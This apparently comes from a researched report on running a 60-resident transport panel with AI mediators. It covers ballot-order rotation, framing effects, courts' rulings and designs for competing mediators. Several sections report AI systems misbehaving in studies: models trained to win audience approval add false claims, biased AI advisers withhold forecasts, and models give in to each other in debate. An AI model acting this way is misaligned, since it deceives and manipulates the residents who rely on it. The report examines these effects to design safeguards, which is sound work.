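Duplicates waste time and can distort a simple count. If residents submit five versions of a question about potholes, its supporters may split their votes and lose all five, or support every version and fill five slots. The audit limits this distortion by counting people, so five versions don't entitle the pothole group to more slots, and a person who submits 50 questions still counts once.

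This protection disappears if one person can pose as many. In Bowling Green, adults who lived, worked or spent time in the area could take part anonymously, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, and the organisers stored no demographic data. Horowitz reports that this made it hard to tell who was taking part. It also makes it hard to tell whether an organised campaign affected the results. Barcelona checked voters in its final round against the municipal census, which keeps out fake residents but requires the city to handle personal data.

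The transport panel has 60 fixed seats, so outsiders cannot add votes, but they can still supply wording. If a cycling group emails every resident a model question and ten submit it, the ten have a fair claim to a slot, provided they care about the issue. But an audit based on text would also give them an unearned advantage, because ten identical questions look like perfect agreement. Ten residents who describe their worries about crossings in their own words would look more divided than they are. This is another reason to ask residents to mark the questions they support.

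People who arrive early or write a lot have more influence in an open process. Small and colleagues acknowledge that statements submitted early in a Polis discussion collect more votes, even though the software gives new ones a boost. The panel can remove this advantage by collecting all 60 questions before showing anyone the list. But it would lose some good questions, because people often think of one only after reading somebody else's. A second, shorter round of submissions would recover some of these but add ten or fifteen minutes.

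None of these methods will find an issue that nobody raises, and the audit compares a slate only with questions participants submitted. A lottery can miss small groups. If 3% of the town's residents use wheelchairs, the chance that a random panel of 60 includes no wheelchair users is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. Residents may also overlook dull subjects, such as what a new cycle lane will cost to maintain in ten years.

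An AI mediator could suggest questions the residents missed, but this would give it back some control over the agenda. The organisers could let it add up to three questions after the residents have submitted theirs, label them as the mediator's, and put them on the ballot with the rest. They should also ask local disability groups, bus drivers and schools for questions, and label those too. A suggestion from either source would need ten residents to mark it before it could take a slot.

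## Rotating the order and wording of issues and options

Once the panel has its six questions, someone still has to decide their order and wording, and the order in which residents see the options. An option may gain support just by coming first. Rotation means showing different groups the same items in different orders or wordings, so that no item always gets the favoured position. Election officials have rotated names on ballots for decades, and the results of those elections are the best evidence on how much order matters.

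### How officials order a ballot

The simplest fair method is a lottery. Officials draw the candidates' names, and every ballot lists them in that order. Each candidate has the same chance of being listed first, but whoever wins the draw appears first on every ballot.

California uses a lottery and rotation to order candidates on the ballot. Before each election, officials put the 26 letters in identical capsules, shake them and draw them one at a time. They then sort the surnames in every contest by this randomised alphabet. In statewide races, this order applies only in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In each later district, the top name moves to the bottom, so in a five-candidate race each candidate would come first in 16 districts.

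New York City rotates the order of names on its primary ballots from precinct to precinct. Only about 80 people vote in each precinct, so each candidate is listed first in a mixture of neighbourhoods.

The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, recommends drawing letters with a bingo spinner or lottery machine, because spectators can see how it works. It also advises officials not to publish the order until candidates can no longer enter. One method in the guide, drawing only a starting letter and then following the ordinary alphabet, is less fair than it looks. With the guide's example candidates, Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams, Tawa has an 8 in 26 chance of coming first (letters M to T), while Williams has a 3 in 26 chance (U to W). North Carolina uses this method but also draws whether to reverse the alphabet, which would bring all five candidates'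 chances to between 17% and 25%.

### What first place is worth

*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) compares candidates' vote shares in the California districts where they were listed first on the ballot with their shares in other districts. The data cover 473 candidates in 80 statewide races, including primaries, from 1978 to 2002.

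| Candidates | Average gain from first place, general elections (percentage points) | Average gain, primaries (percentage points of the party's vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading down a ballot. A voter who knows little about the candidates may stop at the first acceptable name. In a general election, most voters can learn what they want to know from the party label, but in a primary every candidate has the same label. In 7 of 59 primaries, the advantage of being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin.

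*The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) examines the 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, counting votes by ballot position instead of by candidate. In the four-way race for governor, each candidate was listed first in a quarter of the precincts, so the top position would have received 25% of the votes if order made no difference. It received 27.3%. The top position did better than every other position in 71 of the 79 contests. It exceeded its expected share by about 2 percentage points in the statewide races and by a median of 3.6 points in local ones. In a two-way race, a 3.6-point advantage over the expected share means that the top position beats the bottom one by 7.2 points.

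In seven contests the advantage exceeded the winning margin. Anthony Weiner, for example, won a nomination for Congress by fewer than 500 votes out of about 45,000. Koppell and Steen think his opponent would probably have won if her name had come first on every ballot. The research began as evidence for a lawsuit in which Koppell's father, a candidate that year, challenged New York State's use of a lottery to assign first place on the ballot. But the vote counts are public, and the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

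Researchers disagree more about general elections. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, examined eight statewide races in California in 1998, adjusting for party registration and other differences between neighbourhoods. They found 12 cases in which a candidate gained significantly from being listed first, 13 in which one gained from being listed last, and 38 in which one lost votes by being listed first or last. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide elections, reports a small advantage for first place under every statistical method used. The advantage was larger for less prominent offices, in years with higher turnout and in races that were not close.

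The studies disagree less than they seem to, because Ho and Imai's results do not rule out a small advantage. Their margin of error for each major party is about one percentage point either way. All of these studies make a large advantage unlikely for well-known candidates with party labels.

For a town panel, local elections are a closer comparison. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analysed 29,076 local elections in California from 1995 to 2021, all without party labels. Candidates listed first received 10 percentage points more of the vote on average, but most of that gap arose because they were more often in races with few candidates, where everyone's share is higher. Among races with the same number of candidates, being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 points to a candidate's vote share and about 5 points to their chance of winning. The effect was largest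 for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and not statistically significant for mayor.

By the final vote, the residents on the transport panel will know far more about their options than most people know about candidates for county treasurer. An advantage of 2 percentage points would also be only about one vote among 60. Order probably matters more earlier, when residents skim 60 questions and mark the ones they want to discuss. At that stage they are much like voters in a primary for an obscure office. The software can easily show each resident the questions in a different random order.

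### A false effect from the 2000 election

Rotating the order of names gives candidates more equal treatment, but it can be a poor way to measure the effect of order. In an earlier study, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported that George W. Bush did more than 9 percentage points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. The Center for Civic Design's guide still cites this as the largest known effect.

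Ho and Imai show that the result came from differences between the districts. California made one draw for the whole election and then rotated the names in a fixed sequence. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in every seventh district, and those districts happened to have more registered Republicans than the ones where he was listed last. When Ho and Imai compared the districts where he was listed first with all the others, the gap fell to about 1 point, which chance could easily explain.

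The panel would have the same problem if each of its six tables saw the options in a different order. If the table that saw buses first gave buses the most money, the cause might be the order or the ten people sitting there. Organisers who want to measure the effect of order should randomise it for each resident, so that people at the same table see different orders, and record private answers before anyone speaks.

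### What courts have required

American courts have generally objected to rules that always list the same kind of candidate first, but they have been reluctant to require rotation. Tobriner (1975), in *Gould v. Grubb*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Santa Monica could not put sitting councillors at the top of the ballot. The city argued that this helped voters find them quickly, but the court replied that the ballot could label them instead. It also rejected alphabetical order, which would speed up voting but permanently disadvantage people with names late in the alphabet.

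The court called rotation the most equitable system but left the choice of method to legislatures. It accepted lotteries because every candidate has an equal chance and no one group loses every time. In the New York case, a federal court later reached a similar result under the US Constitution and allowed the state to keep its lottery.

That reasoning is less reassuring for a panel that meets once. Over many elections, a lottery gives different candidates the top place, but a panel discussing this year's transport budget would hold only one draw, and only one option could win the top place. If the organisers can easily rotate the options, they have little reason to rely on a lottery that still leaves one option with the advantage.

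Alvarez and colleagues describe a 1998 case in which a court upheld the Alaska legislature's decision to stop rotating candidates' names on ballots. The court accepted that a fixed order would save the state about $64,000 per election cycle on printing and confuse fewer voters. By 2022, however, Alaska was rotating names in federal races and the race for governor.

The losing candidate in the 2001 mayoral election in Compton, California, complained that the city had used the wrong randomised alphabet and put his opponent first. The trial judge, relying on one expert's estimate from other elections, moved enough votes from the winner to the loser to reverse the result. An appeals court overturned that decision. Alvarez and colleagues, two of whom had worked for the city in the case, argue that a court should at most order a new election. Similarly, if a mediator shows a panel the options in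 the wrong order, the organisers should repeat the vote rather than adjust the totals.

Recent federal cases have been decided on whether courts should hear such complaints at all. In Florida, voters and Democratic organisations argued that the candidate listed first gains a "windfall vote" from people who choose the top name, and a district judge ordered officials to stop applying the state's ballot-order law. According to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Mecinas et al v Hobbs* (2020), a court filing, the appeals court then held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. Justia's *Jacobsen v. Florida Secretary of State* notes that the court later withdrew this opinion and issued another, which also found no standing.

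A different federal appeals court let a similar Arizona case go ahead. In each county, the state lists first on the ballot the party that won the most votes there in the last election for governor. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 80% of Arizona's voters would therefore see Republicans first in every partisan race in 2020. Rakoff (2022), in *Brian Mecinas v. Katie Hobbs*, wrote that the Democratic National Committee had standing and that judges could weigh the harm against the state's interest in a manageable ballot. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The State of Arizona's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2022) asked a larger group of judges to reconsider, arguing that the decision conflicted with the one from Florida.

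### Voters who rank in patterns

Randomising the order does not make people read the options. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) examines ballots on which voters rank candidates by filling in a grid. Some voters make a visual pattern regardless of who the candidates are, such as a zigzag or 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page (known as donkey voting).

Before the 2022 elections, Atsusaka asked 354 people in Alaska to rank the four candidates in each of two races. Each person did this twice, with the names randomly ordered each time. In the two races, 31% and 37% of people entered the same pattern of ranks down the list both times, even though 3% or fewer had seen the names in the same order. Someone ranking by preference would usually have needed a different pattern the second time.

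Paid survey respondents may take less care than voters. Atsusaka estimates that donkey votes made up between 0.6% and 3% of the actual ballots in Alaska's Senate race that ranked all four candidates. This estimate assumes that voters had similar preferences in districts that listed the candidates in different orders, the same assumption that failed in the Bush example. The problem seems real, but is probably much smaller than the survey suggests.

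### Choosing the orders for six tables

Suppose a question on the panel's list has three options: buses (B), cycle lanes (C) and road repairs (R). The method used in California would produce the orders BCR, CRB and RBC. Each option appears once in each position.

This still leaves an imbalance. Cycle lanes come directly after buses in two of the orders, while buses never come directly after cycle lanes. That could matter if people judge each option against the previous one. A £500,000 bus scheme may look cheap after an £800,000 cycle lane and expensive after a £200,000 road repair. With three options there are only six possible orders, so the organisers can use each at one table:

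BCR, BRC, CBR, CRB, RBC, RCB

Now each option comes first twice and directly follows each of the others twice.

Using all six orders also cancels out donkey voting, where people rank the options straight down the page. Rotating through only BCR, CRB and RBC can turn donkey votes into a majority cycle. If one person votes this way under each order, two of the three put buses above cycle lanes, two put cycle lanes above repairs, and two put repairs above buses, even though none of them expressed a preference.

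Suppose 12 of the 60 residents rank this way, two at each table, and each of the three orders goes to two tables. Suppose also that the other 48 residents prefer buses to repairs by 25 to 23. The 12 add eight votes for repairs over buses and four for buses over repairs, so repairs win by 31 to 29. With all six orders, the 12 split evenly and buses win by 31 to 29. Twelve is a high assumption, since the highest figure from the Alaskan ballots would mean about two residents, but using all six orders requires nothing extra. The organisers could also ask residents to write the options in order of preference on blank lines, which takes more thought than filling in a grid.

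The panel's six issues can come in 720 orders, and the number grows quickly as issues are added. A Williams design, which statisticians often use in medical trials, needs only six of those orders.

| Table | Order of issues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 6, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 |

Each issue appears once in every position and directly follows every other issue exactly once, so no issue is always left until the end of the day, when everyone is tired. Five issues would need ten orders for the same balance, so six tables would have to run the exercise twice.

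The organisers should draw lots to assign a number to each issue and an order to each table. As with ballots, they should do this in public and only after the wording is final, so that no one can write an option to suit its position.

### Where rotation gets in the way

Rotating the issues makes the panel harder to run. If the tables discuss different issues at the same time, a bus engineer cannot answer everyone's questions in one session. The organisers would have to hold all the briefings first or pay the engineer to visit each table separately.

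The tables also cannot take binding votes as they go, because the one-issue rule requires all 60 residents to vote on the same sum of money. They could discuss the issues in rotated orders and then vote together in a single order. A public draw could set that order, but it would not remove the order's effect on residents whose views on one issue depend on another. When two issues are closely linked, residents would do better to consider both before voting on either.

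Rotating the options within an issue is easier, because everyone still discusses the same subject. Koppell and Steen note that screens could show each voter a different order. If residents at one table see different orders, though, "option 2" could mean buses to one person and repairs to another, so the options need names instead of numbers.

A mediator that reads the options aloud may produce a different bias from one that presents them in writing. Psychologists usually expect the first item to have an advantage in a written list, but the last item to have the advantage in a spoken one, because it is freshest in the listener's mind. Rotation helps in both cases, as long as both the spoken and written orders change.

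Listing each option first equally often doesn't guarantee that each benefits equally. Freeder and colleagues found that, among non-incumbents, being listed first gained non-white candidates 1.9 points and white candidates 1.2. An unfamiliar transport option might also gain more than a familiar one. Suppose repairs gain 3 points when listed first, buses and cycle lanes gain 1 point each, and each gain comes equally from the other two options. After a full rotation, repairs are still about 0.7 points higher than they would be without an order effect, and the others are about 0.3 points lower. These differences are small enough to ignore except in a very close vote.

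### Order effects in the mediator

The mediator also receives information in a particular order. If it merges the tables' statements, one statement must come first in its prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the answers' positions and asked again. GPT-4 made the same choice both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in only 24%.

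Those models are now very old, and the DeliberationBank researchers, who built a dataset for testing AI summaries of public opinion, found no meaningful order sensitivity. Even so, organisers should check the model and task they intend to use. They can run the merger six times, once for each order of the tables' statements in the Williams design. If school crossings appear in the summary only when table 3's statement comes first, the mediator has not handled the statements equally.

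As with the draft issue lists, the organisers need to decide beforehand how they will choose among the six summaries. They could choose one by lot and have someone add any request that appears in at least three of the others. Running the model several times with the order unchanged should also show whether the summaries vary just as much. If they do, the cause is the model's randomness.

The Habermas Machine's reward model scores each candidate statement separately, so the order of the candidates doesn't affect their scores. Its generative model still receives several opinions together, and their order could affect the statements it generates.

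### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

Wording is harder to rotate than order. Three options have only six possible orders, but there are too many ways to ask about a transport budget to list them all. Whoever writes the versions therefore decides which considerations the rotation includes.

Versions that differ only in how they express the same facts are called equivalence frames. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die.

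Many items in the transport budget can be worded in more than one way. Last year the town spent £1.2 million on road repairs, so a proposal to spend £500,000 this year is also a proposal to cut repairs by £700,000. Residents may well react differently to the two descriptions. Here it is better to put both on every resident's sheet, which takes one extra line and means nobody has to choose between them.

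This works only if the two versions are equivalent. A newcomer to the town can't tell from "Spend £500,000 on repairs" that spending will fall, so they learn something new from the second version. A person should check the figures and ask whether someone who believed one version would have to accept the other.

Emphasis frames, such as the opening questions about traffic jams and about people who have no car, draw attention to different considerations. Neither question follows from the other, so residents who answer them differently have not necessarily made a mistake.

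A sheet with every possible emphasis would be unreadable, so organisers have to choose a few. They could take these from the questions residents submitted for the issue list, keeping the original wording. If bus supporters and drivers disagree about how to introduce the budget, each group could write one version. The mediator could check the length and reading level of both versions but should not write them or choose between them.

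Organisers should remove a misleading question, such as "How would cycle lanes reduce traffic?", instead of rotating it. Giving half the residents that question and the other half "How would cycle lanes make traffic worse?" may balance the average answer, but it still misleads both groups.

### Whether discussion removes the effect

People may correct for a one-sided question when they talk to each other. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested this with articles about campaign finance reform. One version emphasised free speech and the other emphasised the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue with people who had read the same version, and others discussed it in groups that included readers of both.

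Discussion eliminated the effect of the frame in groups that mixed people who had read different versions, but did not reduce it among people who had read the same version. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found that mixed discussion also weakened equivalence frames.

This is a reason not to give each table its own frame. If three tables discuss traffic jams and the other three discuss people without cars, everyone at a table starts from the same emphasis, and discussion did not help under that arrangement. It would be better to give five residents at each table one question and the remaining five the other. They would answer privately and then see both questions before the discussion, much as opposing mediators could present opposed frames side by side.

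Two differences limit how far these results apply to the panel. Druckman and Nelson's participants read one article and had one conversation, while an AI mediator can repeat a frame in every prompt and summary. Mixing the residents' questions would do little good if the mediator then described the whole discussion as being about traffic. But Druckman and Nelson also found that framing effects tended to fade quickly, so an opening question may have little influence on a vote several weekends later, unless it has already determined which options the mediator drafted.

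### Reporting results by frame

An average can hide a large effect of wording. Suppose 30 residents receive the question about traffic jams and 30 receive the one about people without cars. Each resident says privately, before and after the mixed discussion, whether the town should spend more on buses.

| Opening question | In favour before discussion | In favour after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jams | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
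| People who have no car | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All residents | 33 of 60 (55%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The top two rows show that the discussion reduced the gap between the frames from 30 points to 7, although the totals in the bottom row suggest that it changed almost nothing. If the organisers had published only the totals, readers would not know that support for buses depended heavily on how the question was framed before the discussion, and much less afterwards.

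The initial 55% also depends on the organisers' choice to split residents equally between the two questions. If 40 residents had received the traffic question and 20 the other, the same rates of support would have produced 30 votes out of 60, which is not a majority. An equal split is easy to defend when there are two frames, but it doesn't make the average a true level of support independent of wording. The organisers should publish the result for each frame, the exact wording, who wrote it and how many people received it.

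Small panels make it hard to tell a framing effect from chance. With 30 residents per frame and support near 55%, chance alone produces a gap of at least about 25 points roughly one time in 20. The initial gap of 30 points is therefore probably real, while the final gap of 7 points could easily be chance. Two frames are enough for a panel of this size, because using four frames with 15 residents each would raise the threshold for comparing any two of them to about 36 points.

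Requiring a majority under both frames would block many decisions for no good reason. If 57% of residents support more buses and the wording has no effect, at least one of the two groups of 30 will still fail to produce a majority nearly half the time. The organisers could instead commit to a second discussion if the gap after the first exceeds 25 points and the two groups have opposite majorities. If that doesn't resolve the difference, the panel should tell the council that its answer depends on how the question is asked.

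For a question about money, the organisers can report the median for each frame. Suppose residents whose question began with traffic jams want £400,000 for buses, and those whose question began with people without cars want £600,000. The council learns more from these two figures than from a combined figure of £500,000, because it can see that the disagreement is partly about what the budget is for.

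The main drawback of rotating frames is that residents may answer different questions. A mediator that merges their comments could mistake differences between the questions for disagreement between residents, or assume that residents who were asked about traffic oppose evening buses because they didn't mention them. The mediator should keep each comment with the question that prompted it, and organisers should allow time for residents to answer the question they were not asked. At three minutes each, that adds three hours of residents' time across the panel.

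The final ballot should use the same wording for everyone, such as "How much of the £1.5 million should go to buses?" Even this wording emphasizes sums of money over who will be able to travel, but the votes have to add up to one budget, which is possible only if all 60 residents answer the same question.

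## Using competing or adversarial mediators

If one AI mediator drafts everything, residents can compare a slanted summary only with their own memory of the discussion, even if the opening question rotates. A second AI gives them something else to compare it with.

| Design | What the AIs do | What residents see | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel drafting | Each mediator writes a full draft from the same comments | Two or three complete drafts | Residents vote for a draft |
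| Opposing sides | One mediator argues for an option and another argues against it | Two arguments | Residents vote on the option itself |
| Drafter and critic | One mediator writes a draft, and a second AI lists missing issues and slanted wording | One draft and a list of objections | Residents accept or reject each objection |

Suppose the transport panel's mediator summarises the first session as a debate about traffic. A rival draft might describe the same comments as a debate about how people without cars get to work. Residents who read both can see that the first summary was only one way to frame the comments.

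People make the final choice in every design. An AI that picked the best draft or ruled on the critic's objections would regain the discretion the organisers were trying to limit.

Using several AIs doesn't by itself spread control of the agenda. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a working system in which one person deliberates with two AIs from different companies. A third AI, the moderator, sets the agenda and the rules, decides who speaks next and summarises progress. All 12 people who tested the system said it helped them consider multiple perspectives, but the moderator had no competitor in setting the agenda.

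Mediators that draft in parallel should also finish their drafts before seeing each other's. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked pairs of models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. When the models answered separately, they agreed from the start in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to conform to answers they had already seen.

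The mediators also should not negotiate a joint text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially gave different verdicts in about 46% of the 1,000 cases. After reading each other's reasons, Gemini changed its verdict in roughly nine out of ten of those disagreements, while GPT-4.1 changed its own in only six cases altogether. A summary negotiated by those two would mostly reflect GPT-4.1's views.

### When biased advisers can serve one user well

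Under some conditions, a person can get good advice from several AIs even though none of them shares her aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out these conditions in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In one of their examples, a doctor consults several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's goals are to help the patient recover and to sell its sponsor's drug. If all the companies take part, the AIs' biases cancel out.

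The same reasoning applies to a resident who must choose between buses, cycle lanes and road repairs, and consults AIs that know things she doesn't, such as passenger forecasts. In this table, u is what each option is worth to her on a scale from 0 to 10. The bias b adds 2 points to buses and subtracts 2 points from repairs.

| Option | Resident (u) | AI 1 (u + b) | AI 2 (u − b) | AI 3 (u + 2b) |
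|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Cycle lanes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Road repairs | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The average of AI 1 and AI 2 is 6, 4 and 7, which matches the resident's own scores. No weighted average of AI 1 and AI 3 does this, because it always equals u plus between one and two times b, which puts buses above repairs.

The set of all weighted averages of the AIs' aims is their convex hull. Collina and colleagues require the user's aims to lie in it, or close to it. Formally, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

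|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every option and every possible state of the facts. Each U is one AI's aims, and ε is the largest remaining mismatch. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

Suppose the resident wrongly believes that buses would do more for her than repairs, and an honest briefing on the forecasts would lead her to choose repairs. She would gain 1 point. AI 1's score would fall from 8 to 5 if it briefed her, but AI 2 would gain 5 points, so it has a reason to tell her.

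This is true of any honest briefing that helps her. If the briefing raises u by g and changes b by d, AI 1 gains g + d and AI 2 gains g − d. These gains add up to 2g, so at least one is positive. With AI 1 and AI 3, the gains are g + d and g + 2d, and both can be negative. Here AI 1 would lose three points by being honest and AI 3 would lose seven, so neither would brief her, and the two advisers would appear to her to agree.

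The proofs use a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no AI can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, because otherwise at least one of the AIs would gain by switching to whatever the aligned AI would say. Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which differ in how the user behaves.

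| What the user does | What else the proof assumes | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the AIs, then makes the best choice she can | One aligned AI could have led her to the best choice that everyone's information allows | Within 2ε of an aligned AI |
| Talks to all the AIs, honestly reports how good each option looks, and usually but not always picks the best | What she knows is less useful once she has learned what the AIs know, and vice versa | Close to the best possible choice, minus 2ε and allowances for errors in her estimates and choices |
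| Evaluates all the AIs, then uses only the one that serves her best | Nothing further about the information | Within 2ε of an aligned AI |

All three versions also assume that the AIs have the same information, each commit beforehand to a fixed way of responding, and reach an equilibrium. The user must know how each AI responds and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. Commitment is fairly realistic, because a supplier fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The other assumptions are much less realistic, and Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They point out that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

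The version in which the user settles on one AI is probably the most relevant to the panel, since it resembles choosing a mediator after a trial period. But it requires residents to judge how well each AI would serve them, and a small shift in spending is hard to spot in that time.

### What the survey data show

To see whether real opinions meet the condition, Collina and colleagues compared the answers of nine language models with those of 50 people from each of four Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each person, they looked for the weighted combination of models that best matched that person's answers. The best combination consistently came closer than the best single model, and the match generally improved as they added models.

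This is encouraging but doesn't establish that ε is small, because the researchers measured the average squared error, while the theorems depend on the largest error for any option. A combination can match a resident well on most questions and still be badly wrong about buses. The researchers also treated the models' survey answers as aims, although the models had no aims of their own in this test.

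In another test, the researchers wrote 100 variations of a prompt for rating films and compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted combination had a squared error more than 70% lower than the best single prompt, but a simple average did worse than that prompt. This is a reason for the panel not to give mediators' drafts equal weight when merging them.

### From one user to 60 residents

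These theorems assume a single user with one set of aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. A version of the guarantee holds for every user if each AI can respond to each user differently, but if each AI must treat all users alike, there are equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful.

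Suppose AI 1 wants bus supporters to see the passenger forecasts, but cares even more about hiding the forecasts from drivers. AI 2 has the same preferences with the two groups swapped. In private conversations, AI 1 would show the forecasts to bus supporters and AI 2 would show them to drivers. But if all 60 residents read the same document, such as a panel's shared summary, each AI does better by leaving the forecasts out.

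The researchers prove that competition can still work with shared documents under a stronger condition, that each AI's aims be a weighted combination of the users' own. When they tested both conditions on survey data, the errors were about 40% larger for this one than for the weaker one. Private briefings would avoid the problem, but people at the same table would have read different things, and nobody could easily check what an AI had told someone else.

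Even the version with private briefings doesn't fit a vote very well. It assumes that each AI's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's choice. An AI whose payoff depends on whether the bus budget passes doesn't meet that assumption, because one resident's vote matters only when the others are almost evenly divided. The guarantee also concerns how well each person chooses by her own standards, so it doesn't identify a fair compromise between residents who want buses and residents who want repairs.

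### Competing for approval

In Collina and colleagues' model, AIs compete to influence what a user does, and the user can't be fooled about what the AIs' messages imply. Competition for the approval of an audience that can't check the facts may have very different effects.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. The audience compared two messages at a time, and the researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In the version shown here, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

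| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model said a protective smartwatch case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Both models also used more populist language in election statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

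Most of the absolute changes are small. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing false claims rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou's abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under another training method, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The simulated audience seems to resemble a real one to some extent. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

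These results don't contradict the convex-hull theorems, because the audience saw only the messages and had no way to check them. Residents are in a better position because they wrote the comments that the mediators summarise and can complain if a draft misrepresents them. They have much less protection against a false claim about what a cycle lane costs.

The training was also essential to the result. Mediators risk becoming less truthful when a supplier collects residents' votes from hundreds of panels and trains the next version to win more of them, rather than when residents simply choose between two drafts in a single session. A council can reduce this risk by forbidding suppliers to train on residents' votes, or by requiring them to check the new version's factual accuracy as well as its popularity.

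### How people respond to competing arguments

Experiments on framing suggest that hearing both sides helps people apply their own values. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), asked people whether a group with extreme political views should be allowed to hold a rally. Some heard about the importance of free speech, some about the risk of violence and some about both. Hearing only one frame pushed people towards its conclusion. Those who heard both were more likely to take the side that matched their existing principles.

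Opposing frames don't always balance, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people rate how persuasive various frames were, then showed different combinations of those frames to other people. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often. But a frame can be strong because it is familiar or frightening, so the winning frame isn't necessarily the better argument.

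An AI mediator assigned to argue a side may not argue both sides equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect described in its title, but its judges were language models, so the effect on people may differ. Its measure of a model's beliefs was also fairly weak. Organisers can use Chong and Druckman's method of asking a few outsiders to rate both arguments before the panel sees them. If they find the case for buses much stronger, the organisers can have both mediators argue each side and use the better version of each.

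Evidence on factual questions comes from AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with advice from a single AI consultant by having people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from the AIs. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from the consultant. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the consultant disagreed with their existing beliefs.

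A person with one persuasive adviser can therefore end up worse off than before, and a rival adviser can prevent that. The result applies most directly to disputes about facts, such as how many people would use an evening bus, and less to whether the town should value those passengers more than smoother roads. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds a reason to let residents do the judging instead of a weaker AI model.

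### How different the models really are

Rival mediators help only if they have different blind spots, and current models share many. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A standard formula shows how much independent judgement remains. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

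k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. With the forecasters' average correlation of 0.77, three mediators would be worth about 1.2.

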